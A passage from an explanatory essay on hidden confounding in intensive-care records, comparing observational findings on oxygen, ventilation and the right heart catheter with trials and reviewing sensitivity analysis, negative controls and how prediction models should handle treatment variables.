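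But the association in the records is so strong that, if it were causal, even a small change in oxygen saturation should have had a visible effect on deaths. Suppose the conservative approach reduced the share of time spent at 94 to 98% by just ten percentage points. If van den Boom and colleagues' odds ratios applied evenly across the scale, deaths would rise by roughly 4 to 5 percentage points, whereas the upper end of the UK-ROX interval is 2.0. A ten-point reduction is plausible because patients in the conservative group spent an average of 35 more hours at 88 to 92%, out of at most 240 hours of recording. But some of those hours may have replaced time above 98% or at 93%, so this is only a rough check.

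PILOT tests the curve's shape better because it included a high target as well as a low one. In the high group, 33% of readings showed a saturation of 99 or 100% in a patient receiving extra oxygen, compared with 8% in the middle group. The high group had the lowest death rate of the three, although it should have done worse if such readings were as dangerous as the curve implies. With about 870 patients each in the high and middle groups, the trial could have missed a difference of 3 or 4 percentage points, but its results show no sign of a dip in deaths at the middle target.

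Trials with wider gaps between oxygen targets have not found a clear difference either. *Conservative versus liberal oxygenation targets in intensive care unit patients (ICONIC)* compared target arterial oxygen pressures of 55 to 80 mmHg with 110 to 150 mmHg. Nguyen and colleagues list it among the recent trials that found no significant difference in outcomes. *Low versus high peripheral oxygen saturation directed oxygen therapy* compares its result with van den Boom and colleagues' study. Its low-oxygen group averaged a saturation within the supposedly ideal range but did no better than the higher-saturation group.

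The patients in the records did differ from those in the trials. Van den Boom and colleagues included only people who had needed oxygen for 48 hours, which excludes anyone who died or recovered sooner. UK-ROX enrolled patients within 12 hours of their becoming eligible, and doctors could exclude patients they thought clearly needed a particular oxygen level. In ICU-ROX, enrolled patients were sicker than eligible patients who were not enrolled. It is hard to see why such differences would make a halving of the odds disappear, but they could hide a benefit for a minority of patients.

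The more important difference seems to be that a trial tests an instruction to staff, whereas the curves describe the saturation patients ended up with, which depends on their lungs as well as the instruction. In UK-ROX, patients on the conservative protocol spent an average of 40 hours above the target range while breathing ordinary air. Their saturation was high because their lungs were working well, not because staff were giving them too much oxygen, and in a database those hours would make high saturation look safe.

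The trials therefore give good evidence that choosing a somewhat lower or higher saturation target has much less effect than the records suggest. They do not imply that saturation is unimportant, because no trial aimed for 80%, and staff in UK-ROX kept patients in both groups above 88% nearly all the time. The steep rise in risk at very low saturation may be largely causal, but nobody will test this in a randomized trial.

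An average effect of zero could also hide benefit for some patients and harm for others. According to its entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR), Mega-ROX includes separate trials within the main one because less oxygen might be best for some diagnoses and more oxygen for others.

Cardiac arrest was the most promising such diagnosis. Animal research and observational studies had suggested that a lot of oxygen after the heart restarts might add to the brain damage. The results of ICU-ROX seemed consistent with this. Among its 164 patients with suspected brain damage from lack of oxygen, 43% died within 180 days in the conservative group and 59% in the other, a risk ratio of 0.73 (0.54 to 0.99). Mackle and colleagues called this finding a hypothesis because they had made the comparison after the trial ended and with few patients.

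The LOGICAL trial then tested the idea in 1,840 patients after cardiac arrest. MRINZ's *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest* reports that 38.2% of patients on conservative oxygen survived with good function at six months, compared with 39.7% on liberal oxygen. Chapman's *Oxygen targets don't change outcomes after cardiac arrest* (2026) notes that this agrees with EXACT, an earlier trial that began treatment before patients reached hospital. Observational studies, animal research and a subgroup of a randomized trial had all suggested that conservative oxygen was beneficial, but LOGICAL, which was designed to detect that benefit, did not confirm it.

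### The right heart catheter

Doctors had faced a similar conflict over the right heart catheter, a thin tube passed through a vein and the heart into the artery of the lungs. Its measurements of pressure and blood flow can guide treatment with fluids and drugs. By the 1990s the catheter was common in intensive care, although no adequate trial had shown that it helped.

Connors, Speroff and colleagues (1996), in *The Effectiveness of Right Heart Catheterization in the Initial Care of Critically Ill Patients*, studied 5,735 patients at five American teaching hospitals. They built a propensity score from the factors that a panel of specialists said influence the decision to use a catheter. After matching, patients who received a catheter in the first 24 hours had an odds ratio of 1.24 (1.03 to 1.49) for death within 30 days. The researchers calculated that a missing confounder would have to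 raise both the risk of death and the chance of receiving a catheter sixfold to make a beneficial catheter look harmful.

The result caused alarm and made possible trials that many doctors had considered unethical. In the British PAC-Man trial, published by Harvey, Harrison and colleagues in 2005, 68% of patients assigned to a catheter died in hospital, compared with 66% of the others. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.09 (0.94 to 1.27). In the same year, Shah, Hasselblad and colleagues pooled 13 trials with 5,051 patients and found an odds ratio for death of 1.04 (0.90 to 1.20).

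This episode is less decisive evidence that adjusted records can mislead than people often claim. The two intervals overlap, and a gap between 1.24 and 1.04 could arise by chance about one time in seven. The catheter may also have become safer, or doctors may have become better at using it. The trials did not confirm the harm, but they did not clearly rule out a small one. They did support the study's practical conclusion that doctors had no good reason to use the catheter routinely. Connors and colleagues had a better list of confounders than the oxygen studies and reported a much weaker association, and the trials came much closer to their result.

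### Why no trial can settle the question for ventilation

A trial is ethical only if doctors are unsure which treatment is better. Doctors are sure that a patient who has almost stopped breathing should have a ventilator, so no trial can assign such patients to go without one. No trial can therefore directly check an odds ratio of 2.62 or 6.97 for ventilation. Researchers can randomize only related decisions, such as how to set the ventilator or what to try before intubation.

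Trials of ventilator settings have shown that ventilation can itself cause deaths. In 2000 the Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Network published a trial of 861 patients with injured lungs. Of those given breaths of 6 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight, 31.0% died, compared with 39.8% of those given 12, which was then the usual volume. Some of the association between ventilation and death in old records may therefore be causal. But every patient in the trial was on a ventilator, so the results don't show how many would have survived without one.

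Other trials test treatments that may change how often doctors intubate. SOHO, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, randomly assigned 1,110 patients with failing lungs to high-flow oxygen through the nose or to standard oxygen. Doctors intubated 42.4% of the high-flow group and 48.4% of the standard group. In each group, 14.6% of patients died. The equal death rates seem to suggest that the avoided intubations made no difference to survival.

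The trial is far too small to support that conclusion. With groups of this size, chance could hide a difference of about 4 percentage points in death rates, and the treatment prevented only 6 intubations per 100 patients. Even if high-flow oxygen affected survival only by preventing intubation, the trial could not rule out that ventilation would have saved, or killed, about two thirds of the patients who avoided it. High-flow oxygen might also affect survival in other ways.

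### Emulating a trial of when to intubate

Doctors disagree about *when* to intubate. Since there is little trial evidence on this, some researchers use *target trial emulation*. They write down the trial they would like to run, including who could enter, which strategies it would compare, when follow-up would start and what it would measure, then imitate each part as closely as existing records allow.

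When follow-up starts is especially important. Suppose a study compares patients intubated on day one with patients intubated on day four. Everyone in the second group survived the first three days, and the study leaves out anyone who improved during that time without a ventilator. A trial emulation avoids both problems by following every patient from the moment they meet the entry criteria, including those who never need a ventilator.

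*Oxygenation thresholds for invasive ventilation in hypoxemic respiratory failure* (Yarnell, Angriman and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for when to intubate. Doctors would intubate when oxygen saturation divided by FiO2 fell below 110, 98 or 88. A ratio of 110 corresponds to a saturation of 88% on 80% oxygen, and a ratio of 88 to the same saturation on pure oxygen. The team used a statistical model to predict what would have happened to the same patients under each rule. The table gives the results for the rules with the earliest intubation (110) and the latest (88).

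| Database | Patients | Intubated, early / late rule | Died within 28 days, early / late rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 3,357 | 72% / 19% | 22.2% / 25.7% |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 1,279 | 50% / 19% | 14.6% / 12.7% |

Earlier intubation appeared to prevent about 7 deaths for every 100 additional patients intubated in Boston, but to cause about 6 in Amsterdam. The interval for the difference in deaths excludes zero in both cities, so chance is not an obvious explanation.

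Yarnell and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the patients' underlying risk and on the hospital. That is possible, because a patient who is likely to recover has less to gain from a ventilator and still faces its complications. However, emulation corrects mistakes in a study's design but does not supply missing data. If doctors in Amsterdam intubated patients partly because of warning signs that the database lacks, early intubation would look harmful there even if it helped. The records are not enough to distinguish these explanations. A trial could distinguish them by randomly assigning the threshold for intubation instead of the ventilator itself. This would be ethical within the range of thresholds where doctors already disagree.

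## How can hidden confounding be detected?

Researchers will never test most odds ratios for ventilation in a trial, so they have to look for hidden confounding in other ways. Records alone are not enough, because very different hospitals can produce the same records. In the first invented hospital, 31% of the ventilated patients died, compared with 9.5% of the others, because doctors ventilated the sickest. A hospital that chose patients for ventilation by lottery, and whose ventilators tripled the risk of death, could produce the same figures. If neither dataset includes severity, no calculation can tell the two hospitals apart, even with more patients.

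If the first hospital had ventilated all 14,000 patients, the 1,240 who died on ventilators would still have died, along with anywhere from none to all of the 10,000 others, for a total of between 1,240 and 11,240 deaths. By the same reasoning, ventilating nobody would have led to between 950 and 4,950 deaths. From these figures alone, we can conclude only that the true risk ratio lies between 0.25 and 11.8. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives the general formula for these limits, which the statistician Sjölander derived without assuming anything about the confounder.

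Narrowing the range requires outside knowledge or an extra assumption. Clinicians' disagreement with a model's rules, sudden jumps in a risk curve and a fall in accuracy before the first test order can all be clues to hidden confounding, but interpreting each one takes medical knowledge.

### An effect that doctors would reject

Sometimes an estimate is so implausible that hidden confounding is the best explanation for it. Plečko and colleagues estimated how ventilation changed the risk of death in hospital for the patients who received it. In the first invented hospital, this effect was −7.75 percentage points. The team used MIMIC-III and two European databases, AUMCdb from Amsterdam and SICdb from Salzburg, and adjusted for age, sex, SOFA score and physiological measurements. In all three databases the estimate was well above zero, which would mean that doctors in three countries had made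 their patients more likely to die by ventilating them. The team considers this a near-certain sign of hidden confounding. Experts would accept that ventilation harms some people, but not that it harms, on average, the patients whom doctors chose for it.

The check assumes that doctors already know roughly what the right answer is. This assumption is safe for patients who would otherwise stop breathing, but weaker for borderline cases, where doctors disagree about when to intubate. An estimate can also be implausible for reasons other than hidden confounding, such as adjusting for SOFA scores or blood gases measured after ventilation began.

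The check also misses confounding that produces a believable result. If a treatment prevents half of deaths but confounding makes it appear to prevent only a tenth, nobody will find the result absurd.

### Asking doctors about pairs of patients

A researcher who knows that a confounder is missing still has to work out what to record next time. Plečko and colleagues point out that the doctor must have had access to any hidden factor that influenced the decision to ventilate. But listing every unrecorded cause of both ventilation and death is daunting, so they propose showing the doctor two patients, one ventilated and one not, and asking the easier question of why the decisions differed.

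The answer will be more useful if the recorded data do not already explain the difference. The study compares four ways of choosing pairs.

| Strategy | How the two patients compare |
|---|---|
| Covariate matching | Same recorded values |
| Propensity matching | Same estimated probability of ventilation |
| Dominance | The ventilated patient looks no sicker on any recorded measure |
| Random pairing | No restriction |

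If both patients have a SOFA score of 5, the doctor cannot cite the score to explain why only one was ventilated, and may instead mention that this patient was struggling to breathe. The score is an even less likely explanation if the ventilated patient has a score of 5 and the other has a score of 10. A difference in sex would make the hidden factor harder to find, because the doctor might cite sex instead.

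Plečko and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ventilated patient in a matched pair will tend to be worse on the hidden factors. Doctors must be more likely to ventilate patients with worse hidden signs, and those signs must tend to occur together. Hidden and recorded severity must also be only loosely related, as they might be if the record covered the heart but lacked information about the lungs.

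The invented hospital shows why that last condition matters. In the version where the severity record is wrong for one patient in five, suppose we pair a ventilated patient with an unventilated one, both listed as severe. In 64% of such pairs, only the ventilated patient is truly severe, and in 2% only the unventilated patient is. With dominance, we would instead pair a ventilated patient listed as mild with an unventilated one listed as severe. Hidden severity then explains the decision in only 30% of pairs, and in 18% only the unventilated patient is truly severe. Dominance does badly here because the record is a noisy measure of true severity, which is the hidden confounder.

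The team also modelled the doctor's answer. If the ventilated patient is worse on N hidden factors and D recorded ones, and the doctor names one of these at random, the chance that the doctor names a hidden factor is N ÷ (N + D). With three hidden factors and one recorded factor, the chance is 75%.

To test the strategies against a known truth, Plečko and colleagues took real MIMIC-III patients with 12 recorded variables and hid ten conditions that software had found in the clinical notes, such as pneumonia and heart failure. They then simulated treatment decisions and outcomes so that each hidden condition raised the chance of both ventilation and death, while ventilation lowered the odds of death by about 18%. Covariate matching and dominance found hidden factors most often, followed by the propensity-based strategies and then random pairing. The simulation is a fair test of how to choose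 pairs, but it assumed that the expert never overlooks or invents a reason. One of the ten conditions was Bloom syndrome, a very rare genetic disorder, so the software probably misread a common abbreviation.

### What 2,000 pairs revealed

For the test on real decisions, the team again questioned no doctors. It used the clinical notes as a substitute for what doctors knew, and a language model as a substitute for the doctor. The procedure had four steps:

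1. Train the language model to predict ventilation from the physiological data and the notes.
2. Select 2,000 pairs of patients with similar probabilities of ventilation according to the physiological data alone.
3. List the medical concepts that appear in the ventilated patient's notes but not in the other patient's.
4. Delete each concept from the notes in turn, and keep it as a candidate confounder if the predicted probability of ventilation falls by more than one percentage point.

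Plečko and colleagues judged 17 of the 20 most frequent candidates clinically plausible. Of these 17, eight concerned the lungs, including pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and shortness of breath. Three were signs of infection or inflammation, three concerned bleeding or injury, and three concerned the heart and circulation. The remaining three candidates (pain, nausea and swelling) were less specific.

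Of the plausible concepts, adding those for lung and infection to the adjustment slightly lowered the estimated effect of ventilation, but adding the other two groups raised it again. None of the estimates differed significantly from the original, and adjustment did not reduce the effect to zero.

The team suspects that the notes are too incomplete, since even a highly relevant finding such as fluid around the lungs is recorded for only a minority of patients. That is credible, since adjusting for the faulty severity record in the invented hospital also removed little of the bias. Another possibility is that some of the notes date from after intubation. A ventilator can cause pneumonia or a collapsed lung, so in that case these concepts may be consequences of treatment. The 17 out of 20 is also hard to judge without knowing how many common concepts from intensive care notes would have seemed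 plausible anyway.

The method can suggest what to measure, but Plečko and colleagues say it cannot confirm that any particular candidate is a confounder. It will also miss anything doctors act on but cannot put into words.

### How strong would the hidden confounder have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. It does not test whether such a confounder exists, so readers must judge how likely that is. Two numbers describe the confounder's strength. R_T is its prevalence among treated patients divided by its prevalence among untreated patients, and R_D is the number of times it multiplies the risk of death.

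Suppose that the treatment has no effect at all. The factor creates the largest false association when every treated patient has it, so that one untreated patient in R_T has it too. The treated patients then die at R_D times the basic rate, and the untreated ones at 1 + (R_D − 1) ÷ R_T times that rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the *bounding factor*:

> bounding factor = (R_T × R_D) ÷ (R_T + R_D − 1)

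Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, prove that no confounder of this strength can inflate a risk ratio by more than the bounding factor. This holds for confounders with many levels, for several confounders at once, and for treatments that have an effect. The true risk ratio must therefore be at least the observed one divided by the bounding factor. In their example, the observed risk ratio is 2.1. A confounder with both strengths equal to 2 has a bounding factor of 1.33, so the true ratio would still be at least 1.58.

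The *E-value* is the strength at which a confounder could explain the whole association if R_T and R_D were equal. Setting both to E and the bounding factor to the observed risk ratio, RR, gives:

> E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR
>
> E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the first invented hospital, the risk ratio is 31% ÷ 9.5%, or 3.26, and the E-value is 5.98. To explain away the whole association, a hidden factor would have to be about six times as common among ventilated patients and multiply the risk of death by about six. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) quotes the advice that a large E-value means "considerable unmeasured confounding" would be needed, and many readers would find 5.98 reassuring.

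They would be wrong, because severe illness in this hospital is a strong enough confounder to make a real benefit look like harm. It multiplies the risk of death by 10 and is 7.5 times as common among ventilated patients (75% against 10%). Its bounding factor, the most it could distort the risk ratio, is therefore 75 ÷ 16.5, or 4.55. Dividing the observed risk ratio of 3.26 by 4.55 gives 0.72, and the true ratio is 0.80. The actual distortion is 4.08, a little below the limit, because a quarter of the ventilated patients are mildly ill.

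An E-value of 6 might be reassuring in a study of diet, where few unmeasured habits have such strong effects, but it is much less so when the unmeasured variable is the reason for the treatment. In the Bogotá study of acute respiratory distress syndrome, the adjusted risk ratio of 3.18 has an E-value of 5.8. But the adjustment left out any decline after admission, which could plausibly have been very strongly linked to both intubation and death.

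The E-value formula requires a risk ratio, and entering an odds ratio instead can make a result look much more robust when death is common. The adjusted odds ratio of 2.62 from Fuqing would give an E-value of 4.7 if entered directly, but it corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.8, which gives an E-value of 2.9. The E-value for the lower confidence limit is about 2.1, so laboured breathing that was twice as common among the ventilated patients and doubled the risk of death would come close to making the result statistically non-significant.

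The bias from a hidden factor also depends on how common the factor is. For the right heart catheter, the odds ratio of 1.24 has an E-value of at most 1.8, far below the sixfold links calculated in the 1996 study. One likely reason is that the E-value is based on the worst case, where every treated patient has the factor. If 6% of the catheter patients and 1% of the others had it, it would have to raise the risk of death about sixfold to produce that odds ratio.

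*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) criticises E-value analyses for assuming this worst case and equal strengths, and for being unable to handle complex confounders with many dimensions. Ding and VanderWeele's proof does cover such confounders, but it is hard to apply to them in practice because the analyst would have to guess how much more dangerous the worst combination of hidden factors is than the best one.

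### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the treatment cannot have an effect. If an association appears anyway, something else must have caused it.

The best-known clinical example is a 2006 study of influenza vaccination by Jackson and colleagues, which covered 72,527 Americans aged 65 and over. During the influenza season, the risk of death among vaccinated people was 0.56 times that of unvaccinated people, as if the vaccine prevented almost half of all deaths. Before the season, the ratio was 0.39. The vaccine could not have caused this lower risk, because there was hardly any influenza to prevent. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, perhaps because those close to death no longer went to the clinic. This is the opposite of what happens with ventilators, where treated patients are sicker than untreated ones to begin with.

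A similar check for ventilation could use something recorded before the decision to intubate. Suppose ambulance crews had noted fast breathing in 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill patients, and the analyst had not used these notes. If adjusting for the faulty severity record had made the ventilated patients and their comparison group alike, fast breathing would be about equally common in both. Instead, 65% of the ventilated patients and 33% of the comparison group would have been breathing fast. A ventilator cannot change how someone breathed an hour earlier, so the adjusted groups must have differed from the start. The analyst could then add the ambulance notes to the adjustment, although they would capture only part of the missing severity.

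Using a negative control outcome to detect hidden confounding assumes that the treatment cannot affect the control outcome and that the same hidden causes affect both the control and the outcome of interest. The second assumption often fails. For example, using the number of earlier hospital admissions as the control might detect chronic ill health but not a sudden deterioration on the day of intubation. Finding no association between the treatment and the control is therefore little evidence against confounders that the control was not suited to detect.

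Tjandra and colleagues recommend negative controls and a *global null analysis*, in which the researcher invents a treatment with no effect and checks that the method finds none. The null analysis is a good way to catch errors in the method, but it cannot reveal hidden confounding in the real data, because the researcher decides who gets the invented treatment and no doctor's unrecorded impression can influence that choice. They also suggest comparing several types of model. Agreement between the models is limited evidence against hidden confounding, because they all lack the same information.

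### Comparing hospitals

Hospitals differ in how readily they ventilate patients, and researchers can use this variation to test for hidden confounding. Suppose two hospitals each treat 4,000 severely ill and 10,000 mildly ill patients but don't record severity. The risks of death are the same as in the earlier example. The first hospital is the one from that example, and the second ventilates 3,600 of its severely ill patients and 4,000 of its mildly ill ones.

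| Patients ventilated | Died, ventilated | Died, not ventilated | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (29%) | 1,240 (31.0%) | 950 (9.5%) | 2,190 |
| 7,600 (54%) | 1,600 (21.1%) | 500 (7.8%) | 2,100 |

Both ventilated and unventilated patients do better at the second hospital, although neither hospital gives better care. The second hospital ventilates more people, which adds milder cases to its ventilated group and removes more severe cases from its unventilated group. If the records explained the decision to ventilate, patients with the same records and the same treatment would have the same death rate at both hospitals. Their death rates differ, which is a sign of hidden confounding.

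Comparing the two hospitals' totals correctly suggests that ventilation helps. The second hospital ventilated 3,600 more patients and had 90 fewer deaths, a benefit of 2.5 percentage points per additional patient ventilated. But a comparison within either hospital suggests serious harm, of 21.5 percentage points at the first and 13.2 at the second.

All of this depends on the hospitals differing only in their willingness to ventilate. A hospital with more ventilators may also have more nurses, or may receive sicker patients from its neighbours, and either could produce a gap in death rates without any hidden confounding within the hospitals. A researcher cannot tell from the gap alone which explanation is correct. The same problem arose with the conflicting results from Boston and Amsterdam on when to intubate.

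The test also fails if doctors everywhere respond to the same unrecorded signs in the same way. Results from all three of Plečko and colleagues' databases pointed towards harm, so a researcher who looked only for disagreement between them would have found nothing wrong.

### Using a trial to measure the bias

If researchers have tested the same treatment in a randomized trial, they can estimate the confounding directly by dividing the risk ratio from the records by the one from the trial. For the first invented hospital, this gives 3.26 ÷ 0.80, or 4.08. A real trial's estimate has a margin of error, so a cautious researcher divides by the end of the confidence interval closer to the result from the records, which gives a lower bound on the confounding.

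Ding and VanderWeele's results also show how strong the hidden factor must be to account for the gap:

> larger of R_T and R_D ≥ [RR_records + √(RR_records × (RR_records − RR_trial))] ÷ RR_trial

In the invented hospital, the minimum strength is 7.6. A researcher with the trial result would know that the records were missing a confounder at least that strong, but not what it was.

Oxygen treatment provides a rough real example. In the MIMIC-III comparison of oxygen strategies by Gani and colleagues, the ratio of the adjusted risks of death was 1.81. The lowest and highest targets in the PILOT trial produced saturations similar to those in that comparison, and the upper end of the trial's confidence interval corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.26. If the trial result applied to the MIMIC-III patients, confounding must have inflated their ratio by a factor of at least 1.44. To do so, the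 hidden factor's link with at least one of oxygen strategy and death must have had a strength of at least 2.2. This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the MIMIC-III estimate, and PILOT counted deaths within 28 days, whereas the MIMIC-III comparison counted them within 90.

For the right heart catheter, the bound is close to zero because the result from the records was so close to the upper end of the pooled trials' interval. The records could still have been confounded. A small trial has a wide interval, so it can detect only severe confounding, and two hidden biases in opposite directions could cancel out.

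This approach assumes that the patients and treatments in the trial were similar to those in the records, because a real difference in effect between the two groups would look like confounding. It also needs a trial, so nobody can apply it directly to the choice between ventilation and no ventilation.

### Ranking the confounders that are on record

The name *ConfoundingSHAP* might suggest a solution to the whole problem, but the method deals only with recorded variables. It divides the confounding in an unadjusted comparison among them. Its starting point is a bias function, where S is the set of variables that the analyst has adjusted for:

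> bias(S) = treated–untreated difference after adjusting for S − effect after adjusting for everything on record

The method computes this bias, averaged over patients, for many sets of variables. It then uses the Shapley rule to assign each variable its average contribution to removing the bias. These contributions add up to the total bias of the unadjusted comparison.

These credits differ from ordinary SHAP values because a confounder must be related to both treatment and outcome. A hospital's shortage of ventilators may strongly affect who gets one without affecting the risk of death in any other way. The shortage would rank highly in a model of treatment decisions, but should receive almost no credit here. In simulations with 17 variables, five of them confounders, the method consistently ranked those five highest. In data from a randomized HIV trial, where there should be no confounding,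 all the credits were close to zero.

The paper also applies the method to the right heart catheter data. A score of acute illness was among the leading confounders, as we would expect. The patient's identification number, which the researchers had included as a check, received almost no weight.

The first invented hospital shows the limits of this method. The unadjusted difference is +21.5 points, and the true average effect across all patients is −3.6. With a perfect severity record, the method therefore attributes 25.1 points to confounding by severity. With the faulty record, adjusting for everything available still gives an effect of +15.1 points. The method takes this as the true effect and reports only 6.4 points of confounding. It does not detect the other 18.7 points because it assumes that no confounder is missing.

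A credit of zero can also be misleading, since a variable may increase the bias in some combinations and reduce it in others. Still, the ranking can help with sensitivity analysis. If a recorded severity score is a powerful confounder, an analyst should be slow to rule out that the unrecorded part of severity is one too.

### Do clinicians notice a flawed model?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians catch a model's mistakes when they can see an explanation, as developers often suggest they will. In a randomized experiment in 2022 and 2023, they showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians also saw predictions, some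 from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. Half also saw a heatmap of the X-ray areas that influenced the prediction.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each model added or took away.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

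One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that its heatmaps highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these errors to be obvious. But the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore cannot rule out a worthwhile benefit, though even a gain of 7.2 points would not have restored much of the lost accuracy. It was also an online survey, and clinicians may have been less careful than with real patients.

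Later research is mixed. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin conditions. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) appears to summarise the same research, by Xu and colleagues. Explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the model uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But Xu says in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that physicians also deferred more when they saw the recommendation before forming their own opinion, particularly if a language model had written the explanation.

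AI training may not be enough protection. NEJM Clinician describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still did significantly worse than those given correct suggestions, although the trial tested wrong advice, not explanations. However, the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones.

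*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* comes closest to testing a SHAP ranking. In it, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The model's suggestions strongly influenced their choices, but adding a simple list of important features made no further difference. How useful the doctors said they found the explanations was unrelated to how much the explanations affected their prescriptions, so a hospital cannot tell whether explanations work by asking doctors if they find them useful.

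Confounding by treatment is probably harder to notice than the reliance on bone density in Jabbour and colleagues' pneumonia model. Bone density looks out of place in a pneumonia diagnosis, but ventilation at the top of a mortality ranking looks reasonable because doctors know that ventilated patients often die. The clinicians who exposed the hidden role of intubation in MIMIC-II had an advantage because they judged the risks before any model's answer could influence them.

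## What should model builders do with treatment variables?

A model builder can keep ventilator status as an input, delete it, or build a different kind of model that estimates the effect of ventilation. The right choice depends on how the hospital will use the prediction. A manager planning beds needs to know how patients will fare under the care they are likely to receive. A warning system has to work before anyone has reacted to the problem. A doctor deciding whether to intubate needs estimates of the patient's risk with and without intubation.

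### Ranking patients under current care

It usually makes sense to keep the treatment marker in a model used for planning beds or preparing a family for bad news. Van Geloven and colleagues mention care planning and psychological support as uses of an ordinary prediction model that avoid the problems of using one to guide treatment decisions.

In the first invented hospital, when the severity record is wrong for one patient in five, a model that uses only recorded severity has an AUROC of 0.67. Adding ventilator status raises it to 0.73, because doctors saw how ill the patients were and the record was often wrong. A builder who removes ventilator status because it does not cause the deaths loses this accuracy without gaining anything, provided nobody reads the model as advice about ventilators.

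Such a model stays accurate only while doctors keep treating patients the same way. Chan and Wong consider it legitimate to ignore treatment if the hospital using the model has the same treatment strategy as the hospitals in the training data. They add that a patient with a poor predicted outcome would do better not to follow that strategy, but a poor prediction doesn't imply this. In the invented hospital, a severely ill, ventilated patient has a 40% risk of death, but the risk would be 50% without the ventilator.

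The advice to keep the marker doesn't apply when comparing hospitals. If the model includes ventilator status, a hospital that ventilates people unnecessarily will have a higher expected death rate, so its actual results will look better than they should.

### What happens when a builder deletes the marker

Suppose the builder deletes ventilator status anyway, but the data still include sedatives, which the hospital gives to 90% of ventilated patients and 5% of the others, and which have no effect on survival. The AUROC is now 0.72, so the model has lost almost no accuracy. But for patients recorded as severe, it predicts a 36.3% risk of death with sedation and 20.6% without. The misleading attribution has moved from ventilator status to sedation, where a reader may find it harder to recognise.

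Real data contain many variables that can stand in for a deleted treatment marker. In MIMIC-III, other variables predicted intubation with 97% accuracy, and in the coma study oxygen measurements moved to the top of the ranking when the researchers removed breathing support from the model's inputs. A builder who deletes a marker should check how well the remaining inputs predict the treatment. If they predict it well, the new explanation needs the same caution as the old one.

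### Warning before clinicians have noticed

Builders of an early-warning model should remove orders and treatments that clinicians start in response to the problem the model is meant to detect, because these will be missing when the warning is most useful. Treatments given for other reasons can stay. Recent chemotherapy, for example, weakens a patient's defences against infection, and staff know about it long before anyone suspects sepsis.

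Deleting columns is not enough here either, because a model can learn from how often a worried nurse measured blood pressure. It is safer to train and test the model only on data from before the first sign in each patient's record that clinicians had recognized the problem, such as a culture order. Those data may still reflect the nurse's worry, but they exclude most of the hospital's response to it.

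Later treatment is a separate problem because, when it succeeds, it can make a dangerous condition look safe. Chan and Wong describe one remedy, a *composite outcome* that counts either the bad event or the treatment. They think it works best when the treatment very probably prevented the event. A warning system for failing lungs could predict "intubation or death", much as the Pittsburgh group's later study counted intensive care for respiratory failure as a dire outcome. But the model would then be partly predicting doctors' decisions, so patients at a hospital that intubates readily would seem to be in more danger.

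### Three habits that mislead treatment decisions

None of the usual approaches to handling treatment in a model gives doctors the two risks they need when choosing a treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) examine three common approaches: including the treatment as a predictor, restricting the data to treated or untreated patients, and ignoring the treatment. The table applies each one to a patient recorded as severe in the invented hospital, using the same faulty record.

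| Method | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| Include ventilation and enter "yes" | 37.2% |
| Include ventilation and enter "no" | 18.8% |
| Use only data from ventilated patients | 37.2% |
| Use only data from unventilated patients | 18.8% |
| Ignore ventilation | 28.0% |
| *True average risk if doctors ventilated all such patients* | *26.2%* |
| *True average risk if doctors ventilated none of them* | *32.7%* |

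Each of the first five numbers is an accurate death rate for some group of patients. But a doctor who decided by comparing 37.2% with 18.8% would withhold a ventilator that lowers the risk of death by 6.5 percentage points.

The PREDICT model has the same problem with its blood pressure medication variable. It gave the woman in the earlier example a risk of 11% on medication and 8% off it. (The 2025 version uses a 75-year-old woman, whose risks are 15% and 11%.) Fitting the model only to people who take no medication would not avoid the problem. That model would also give the woman a risk of about 8%, because it would learn from the same comparatively healthy people.

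Apart from confounding, a model can misrepresent the effect of a treatment or habit by including its consequences as predictors. In a study of more than 17 million British adults, smokers appeared less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. One likely reason is that the model also included lung diseases, which smoking causes, and so removed part of smoking's harm from the estimate. The researchers had warned against reading their results causally, but van Geloven and colleagues report that France nearly left smokers out of its policies for protecting vulnerable people.

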